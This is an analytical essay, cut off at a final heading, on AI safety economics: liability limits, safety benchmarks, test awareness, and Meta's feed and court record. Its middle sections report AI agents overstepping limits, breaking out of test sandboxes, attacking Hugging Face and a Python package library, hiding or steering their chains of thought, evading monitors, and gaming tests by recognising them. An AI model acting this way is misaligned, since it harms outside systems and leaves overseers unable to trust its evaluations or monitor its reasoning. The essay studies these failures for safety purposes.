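Suppose a developer will give up 5% of a model's usefulness for safety, but a system for monitoring the model would reduce its usefulness by 10%. If researchers cut that loss to 5%, the developer would adopt the system without caring any more about safety than before. Alternatively, somebody could persuade the developer to accept the 10% loss. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, distinguishes these two ways to make AI safer in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It calls the first an improvement in safety technology and the second an increase in the safety budget.

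The case that the market pays for safety applies mostly to measures that cost developers little. Training on human feedback is the extreme example, because it made models more useful and so was a net commercial gain. Even a developer under heavy pressure will adopt measures like that. There is much less reason to expect the market to produce expensive measures, such as declining to release a model whose risks the developer can't reduce. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like such a measure, although the model's faults might well have annoyed customers too.

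Commercial success can also increase a developer's safety budget. If a developer that takes the risks seriously gains a lead, further progress may be worth less to it, and it can afford to spend more on safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker than it first appears, because rivals learn about advances from released products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

All this assumes that the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they take. Redwood thinks that is realistic if the developer shares the concerns of the people asking for safety but is in a hurry, or if well-informed employees can bargain with it directly, for instance by threatening to leave. Redwood thinks it is much less realistic if the developer is trying to satisfy people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer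 then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the fewest resources, whether or not it does much for safety.

Customers belong on that list too, because they can't easily check how a model would behave if criminals used it, and they have little reason to try. The market may therefore be paying partly for reassurance.

Investors may not reward sacrifices for safety either. The commentator thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of the company's technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors paid a premium for that willingness, the company would have had good reason to advertise it. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one person's interpretation of a cautious legal document, but it suggests Anthropic didn't expect such sacrifices to help it sell shares.

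### Harm that a company can't pay for

Liability is supposed to address harms that customers ignore. A company that has to compensate everyone it harms has a financial reason to protect outsiders as well as buyers. An article in Lawfare points out that American developers already have considerable exposure to liability, because they owe a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it covers people who have never used the product.

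But no company can lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. A company that can lose at most $400 billion faces an expected loss of only $4 billion. If removing the risk cost $10 billion, the company would be $6 billion worse off, even though society as a whole would be $40 billion better off.

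This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, named after Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Shavell wrote that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all the damage. It might also spend too little on making the plant safe.

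In Shavell's theory, a company decides how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would do damage *D*, society does best when the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*D*. Suppose the company has to pay for any accident it causes, but its assets *y* are less than *D*. It can lose only *y*, so if it cares only about its average return, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if they are small enough it takes none.

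How much a company will spend on safety also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it has been, whereas under a negligence rule it pays nothing if it took proper care. Suppose that, in the $5 trillion example, a $3 billion programme of tests would halve the risk to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the company wouldn't fund the programme, because it would save only $2 billion in expected payments. If courts treated the programme as proper care under a negligence rule, the company would fund it, because it would save the full $4 billion. The company wouldn't spend $10 billion on removing the risk under either rule. Courts applying a negligence rule must also decide what proper care is, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to measure safety.

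The $400 billion limit is only an illustration. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the prospectus as quoted by thezvi. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. Victims could probably collect far less than that, because the shares would lose most of their value after a catastrophe. The owners could still lose the full trillion, so they have more reason to be careful than if they could lose only the amount available for compensation. But they would still bear only $10 billion of the $50 billion expected loss.

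Most harms would cost less than a large AI company could pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company with $400 billion could pay the first in full but only 2.5% of the second. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that after human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

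Making it easier to sue would help with the smaller harms. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed draft legislation to do this for people harmed by AI. If victims of a certain kind of harm now win compensation one time in five, a law that doubled their chances would double what developers expected to pay for that harm, but it would not raise the most that a developer could lose.

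Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets before taking part in a dangerous activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements may improve decisions about risk but can also shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. No AI developer could meet a requirement based on a $5 trillion disaster, and Anthropic has told investors that even the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

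Friedman proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, with riskier companies paying larger shares. If five companies could lose $400 billion each, the industry would bear $20 billion of the $50 billion expected loss instead of $4 billion. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others and to share safety tools that it might otherwise keep to itself or never develop. He accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found developers liable.

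## Whether safety test scores track harm

There is little direct evidence that a model with better safety test scores does less harm, because hardly anyone has compared scores with counts of actual harm, as researchers did for Waymo's cars. A court deciding whether a developer took proper care would probably ask for its safety tests anyway, and a large customer comparing two models might do the same, both assuming that better scores mean less harm. The closest substitute for such a comparison comes from the summer of 2026, when developers found that their models had broken into real companies' systems and checked what earlier tests had shown.

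### What the tests count

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each one by hand for the risks it covers, how it turns results into an estimate of risk, and any link between its score and events outside the test.

They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) cover only risks that researchers already understand, usually with a fixed list of prompts such as published jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of a familiar problem, for example by using software to rewrite a prompt until one version gets through. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

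Most of the benchmarks (166, or 79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate. Only 36 grade harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model answers a single message, although some harms develop only over a long conversation.

Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as a rough guide. They also weight obscure and famous benchmarks equally, so their percentages don't describe the tests that large developers run privately, some of which are better. OpenAI, for example, uses simulated attackers that adapt over several messages, and it grades some misbehaviour on a five-level severity scale.

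A plain refusal rate gives every kind of dangerous request equal weight, however rare it is. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 84.8% of one benchmark's requests about violence and extremism and 80.6% of its sexual requests, so it looks about equally safe on both. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, 0.79% of requests concerned violence or extremism and 5.93% were sexual. The formula gives 0.152 × 0.0079, or about 1,200 unrefused requests per million, for violence and extremism. For sexual content it gives 0.194 × 0.0593, or about 11,500. (The paper's main table swaps the two refusal rates and the two results, but its appendix has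 them right.)

A developer trying to reduce the number of bad answers would therefore start with sexual content. That might be the wrong priority, because the formula doesn't account for severity, and one useful answer to somebody planning an attack could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. The formula also relies on real users wording their requests much like those in the benchmark. WildChat's users may not be typical, either.

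Potential harm can depend more on how many people use a model than on its safety score. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts that had caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

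Turning a score into money takes still more information. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of jailbreak prompts that asked for copyrighted material. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by four rough estimates from outside the benchmark: the share of prompts that are of this kind (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the yearly requests to a service with 1,000 daily users (3.65 million), and the typical court award ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year, and an unusually large award of $2.9 million would make it about 90 times higher. A company could put this figure in a budget, but it covers only the company's legal costs, not the harm to anyone else.

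### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score.

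Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers used as a measure of alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment measures were hardly distinct from capability tests.

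Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with model capability. Scores for bias, resistance to jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) generally did not, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer. Work that improves both capabilities and safety is the complementary case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But the score can't show whether a developer did any safety work, because a larger training run would also have raised it. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety. If customers or regulators rewarded these scores, a developer could earn the reward just by building more capable models.

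Newer models fit this pattern only loosely. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as much more capable than any earlier model and apparently the best aligned it had released. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. But Mythos 5, which was more capable than Mythos Preview, did slightly worse on alignment, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). These few models all come from one company, which changes its safety training between releases, so comparing them can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training.

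### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure test awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought, and counting how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5 and found that the model did not always put such awareness into words.

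By 2025, models' ability to recognise tests was already making safety results harder to interpret. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method that cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in controlled tests. The researchers warned that the model might also have become better at recognising tests. If so, part of the drop could come from the model getting better at avoiding detection rather than behaving better.

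The figures are higher for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that, with so much test awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

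OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents, and had Astra and Sol each carry out the final step while another model simulated the software they were using. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed test awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Test awareness that appears in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that doesn't appear there still could.

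A model that notices it is being tested may behave better, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

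Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the setting was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the test overstates the danger, but the institute doesn't yet know whether this is so. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than its score suggests, because it may also behave better.

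### GPT-6 Astra's scores and its reasoning

One of OpenAI's main tests of Astra puts the model in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each has a safe solution. Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of these tests and Astra in 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8% in the tests that covered them, and destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero.

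Those figures are for the models without OpenAI's default instructions, which tell them when to ask for the user's approval. With these instructions, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, so users could expect an improvement closer to 63% than 82%. The instructions alone fixed much of Sol's problem, without a new model. OpenAI designed the test to provoke failures, so neither rate predicts how often they happen in ordinary use.

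Astra also improved on tests that OpenAI built after training it, so it is less likely to have merely learnt to pass particular tests. In one test, a second model blocks an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model encounters a warning or an access restriction, and the rate of attempts to get round it fell from 64% to 19%.

Over the same period, the model's reasoning became harder to monitor. Astra's chains of thought were shorter, sometimes almost empty, and less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Astra also had more control over them. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, researchers asked Astra a question and told it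 to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. A specialised monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the attempted sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

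This affects how far one can trust the good scores. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, so a model whose chain of thought reveals less may get fewer flags for the same behaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that steep seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still mean that the true improvement was less than the measured 53%. The workplace test is less vulnerable to this problem because it concerns what happened in the software.

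### What tests had shown before the break-ins

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which the models had never solved. Agents that were stuck turned a shared software service into a message board, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board.

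Many of the agents had already worked out the right answers from material online. They kept attacking because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the later attacks could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI built a test for this tendency only after the incident, by adding a second, forbidden route to an answer to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs when it had its usual safeguards removed and the longest reasoning time. The behaviour was easy to measure once somebody thought to look for it. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A test of the finished product could therefore have been accurate and reassuring while the same model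 was dangerous inside the company.

Part of the failure had causes other than bad tests. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This part of the failure is therefore poor evidence that safety can't be measured.

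Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's new test, but it attacked outside targets in 12% of the British institute's runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. Both tests measure whether a model that is stuck on a hacking task will go beyond its limits, so a perfect score on one is weak evidence of how the model will behave even in a closely related situation.

Anthropic's incidents allow a closer comparison between scores and conduct. Its models gained access to real systems in four incidents during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because the partner's environment was misconfigured. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them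 to enter a security company's database. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found the fourth in August.

Before the discovery, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 on alignment in its June assessment. It noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, so its tests had found this kind of behaviour. But Anthropic later wrote that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested the model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

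Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into another organisation's system. The results didn't match its general ratings:

| Model | General alignment rating | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Below recent Opus and Mythos models | 12% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's best so far at its release | 31% |
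| Opus 4.8 | Roughly level with Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | Roughly level with Opus 4.8 | 82% |

Based on the general ratings, a reader would have expected similar results from Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and a worse result from Sonnet 5. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, and Sonnet 5 may have done less harm partly because it is a weaker hacker. Anthropic also cautions against using the exercise for fine-grained rankings. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that something in the exercise was fake.

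The exercise isn't a reliable general measure either. Mythos 5 scored 82% in one exercise but zero in a related one, in which Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. All of Anthropic's other released models also scored zero in that simulation. A single alignment score averaged over many situations hides such differences and depends on which situations the testers included.

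Reading the model's reasoning would not have solved the problem. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were not. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed.

Anthropic also relied on misleading test results when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. Only one version's training included exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now says removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

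This is close to what the theory of crowding out predicts, because a clear gain in usability outweighed a loss of safety that the tests couldn't distinguish from noise. But Anthropic also had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and it doesn't mention a rival in its account, so this isn't a pure example. More encouragingly, after the incidents Anthropic built a test of how readily a model argues away evidence that it should stop, scored from 1 (best) to 10. A version of Mythos 5 with more of the alignment exercises averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released version. The better test let Anthropic see how much safety it had given up, and the company says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

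### The safety work that AI can take over

Failures that have a good test are becoming much easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner report giving AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small models, and revised them based on the scores. They improved the scores for all ten failures without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one on deception, while human researchers' methods closed 20%.

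Agents that can see their scores might learn to raise them without making real improvements, as Goodhart's law suggests. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large. The methods still worked in all three cases. This is good evidence of real improvement, but the larger models were still smaller than the ones developers sell, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure.

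These results suggest that developers will soon be able to do a lot of safety work on failures that have a benchmark. They are much weaker evidence that AI can find failures nobody has measured yet, or decide which of them deserve a test, so people may still have to do that part. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen and colleagues, reports that agents also outperformed human researchers on a well-specified alignment problem, and argues that a shortage of researchers limits progress. If agents take over the problems with clear scores, those researchers could spend their time on the neglected problems without them.

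But a developer could also cut the human team, or treat ten improved scores as enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automating alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. A safety case that relies on benchmarks would provide little evidence about a failure that none of them covers. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a test for the behaviour behind their break-ins, but neither had one before the summer of 2026, so until then neither could have given automated researchers a score to improve on that problem.

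## What social media companies said and what they did

People who expect AI developers to neglect safety often cite Facebook. Its record is unusually informative because the company ran experiments that measured how a change affected both the amount of objectionable material people saw and how often they came back. When a change improved one measure and worsened the other, managers had to choose. Leaks, press reports and the trials of 2026 have made some of those choices public. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outsiders know much less about TikTok or YouTube.

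### A feed that rewarded arguments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that Facebook's feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and the media. He gave users' well-being as the reason, citing research that people can feel less lonely when they use social media to connect with people they care about.

Software can't rank posts by well-being, so Facebook used a proxy that it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, using documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. With those weights, a post with 1,000 likes would score 1,000, while a post with 100 angry reactions and 50 substantial comments from people quarrelling would score 2,000. Facebook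 also had a commercial motive, since comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017.

Talking with friends may be a fair sign of well-being if nobody is trying to provoke the conversation. Once Facebook's feed rewarded comments, publishers and politicians learnt that anger produced them, much as Goodhart's law would predict. The company's researchers wrote that the ranking change had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

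Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including no longer favouring posts that the software predicted long chains of people would pass on. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, and false material spread less. When staff wanted to extend the change in April 2020, a manager reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company would reject the change if it materially reduced MSI.

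The Washington Post, drawing on the same leak, reported a different history for the angry-face reaction. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they used Facebook as much as before.

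Similar disputes predate 2018. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, who found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. A small set of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence in these groups. Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. Staff later proposed reducing the reach of posts that hyperactive users favoured. Some executives objected that this could also hurt harmless enthusiasts, and Zuckerberg approved the measure at a fifth of its proposed strength.

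### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

The clearest published case dates from November 2020, when Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of two experiments to the company's internal network. The New York Times reported the results in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

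In the first experiment, people saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watch how often people open Facebook, which the company measures as "sessions." The team wrote in its summary that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," so it tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in the feed than the first had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

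Managers thus reduced bad content only as far as they could without lowering usage. In Redwood Research's terms, the safety budget for this decision was about zero, and the team found an improvement that fitted within it. It is fair both to criticize Facebook for turning down the safer feed and to credit it with making the feed safer than it had been. Roose and colleagues do not say how much sessions fell, so it is hard to tell how large a sacrifice Facebook refused.

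The experiments also measured users' opinions of posts rather than harm. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world, and a feed without such posts would be more pleasant but not obviously safer.

Facebook made another temporary improvement the same month. After the American presidential election, false claims of fraud spread widely, and Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

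One other proposal would have told people that they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Another would have demoted posts that break no rule but attract large numbers of hateful comments. According to people whom Roose and colleagues interviewed, policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second because both would have mostly affected right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that the notices worked less well than the company had hoped, and that malicious users could have posted hateful comments on a page to get its posts demoted.

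If the employees were right, Facebook put fear of political consequences ahead of safety in these cases, which has little to do with what a company can measure. Facebook had been accused of bias against conservatives for years, and a government can harm a company more than a small drop in usage can. Critics who attribute every rejected safety measure to the pursuit of engagement are overstating their case.

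### Giving up usage, and getting it back

Facebook has also accepted lower usage. At the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that changes in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was around two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. No outsider checked the figure, but Facebook depends on advertising and had little reason to exaggerate the loss to its shareholders.

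The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. Zuckerberg argued that stronger connections between people would help the business in the long run, and Facebook was already worried that people were watching passively and commenting less. Revenue in that quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, so the company could easily absorb the loss of two minutes. Still, the episode refutes the simplest version of the critics' view, that a social media company never gives up time spent on its product.

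Accepting less use of a product in the short term sometimes leads to more use later. Meta's analytics team described one such case in 2022, in *Notifications: why less is more*. Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping only the ones they were most likely to value. At first these users used the app less, but over about a year the loss shrank and became a gain. They were also more satisfied.

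Cunningham and colleagues (2024) brought together researchers from industry and universities for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They concluded that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but that platforms can keep still more of them by also using measures of quality and asking users what they want to see.

Short A/B tests miss such effects because habits change slowly. Suppose a cleaner feed immediately cuts each person's visits by 0.5%, but also lowers the share of users who abandon the site each month from 1% to 0.9%. After two weeks, the group with the cleaner feed has about 0.45% fewer visits. The two groups have equal visits after five months, and after a year the cleaner feed has about 0.7% more. A manager who decides after two weeks will reject a change that would have made money.

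Huang, Reiley and Riabov measured this kind of error on Pandora, an online radio service. They gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. By the end, listeners' sensitivity to the adverts was three times what a one-month experiment would have shown.

Even a longer A/B test misses some of the harm a feature causes. If a toxic comment drives somebody away, their friends lose a reason to visit, and those friends may be in either half of the experiment, so comparing the halves understates the damage. If the feature leads to a scandal or a new law, that affects everyone, including people who had the safer version, so the harm won't show up as a difference between the halves.

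This gives the optimists a reasonable argument that some conflicts between safety and profit are conflicts between short-term and long-term results, and that a patient company would face fewer of them. But a year-long test still measures use, so a feature that people find hard to give up would pass easily. The lawsuits accuse Meta of building roughly that kind of feature.

### Statements and records in court

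Lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents for the 2026 trials and could compare them with executives' public statements. The table shows the main outcomes alongside Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about $551 million a day.

| Case | Outcome | Amount | Time Meta took to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict, March | $375 million | 16 hours |
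| Los Angeles, one user | Jury verdict, March | $6 million, with YouTube | 16 minutes |
| New Mexico, child safety | Judge's ruling, August | $567 million | 1 day |
| Coalition of states, child safety | Settlement, August | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years | 31 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | Judge's order, October | $25 billion | 45 days |

In the first New Mexico case, the state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation and mental health. State investigators posed as children on Meta's apps and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and the company's response. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026). They set the maximum penalty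 of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

A judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided the second phase of that case. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they maximised engagement even where this harmed teenagers. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he compared Meta with a factory and the harm to children with its pollution, which is the standard example of an externality. Besides the payment, he ordered some changes, such as stopping Meta's AI chatbots from engaging in romantic or sexual exchanges with minors in the state. But he held that free speech law and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm. According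 to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the same laws kept him from restricting endless scrolling or videos that start by themselves. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the ruling.

The Los Angeles jury ruled on design rather than honesty. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine. She said that addiction to them had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

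Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content she saw. Meta appealed in July and Google said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Jurors thought the design careless and harmful to one person, but their verdict does not show how many other teenagers it has harmed, or that anybody lied.

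The largest penalty came from a separate New Mexico privacy case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles without the users' consent. Judge Francis Mathew pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and the former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge found Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when an app misused their data but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

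Jurors found most of the disputed statements misleading, but decided that New Mexico had not proved that Meta made false claims about removing harmful content, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. The findings against the company are more credible because the jurors rejected part of the state's case.

The size of the penalties is poor evidence of how much harm Meta did. In the privacy case, the jury counted about 43.9 million violations, 585 times as many as in the child safety case. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion. Meta's lawyer argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. This is a fair objection to the sum, but it is irrelevant to whether the statements were true. Meta is appealing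 this case too, and The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* quotes Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, calling the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech".

### Two ways to count harm

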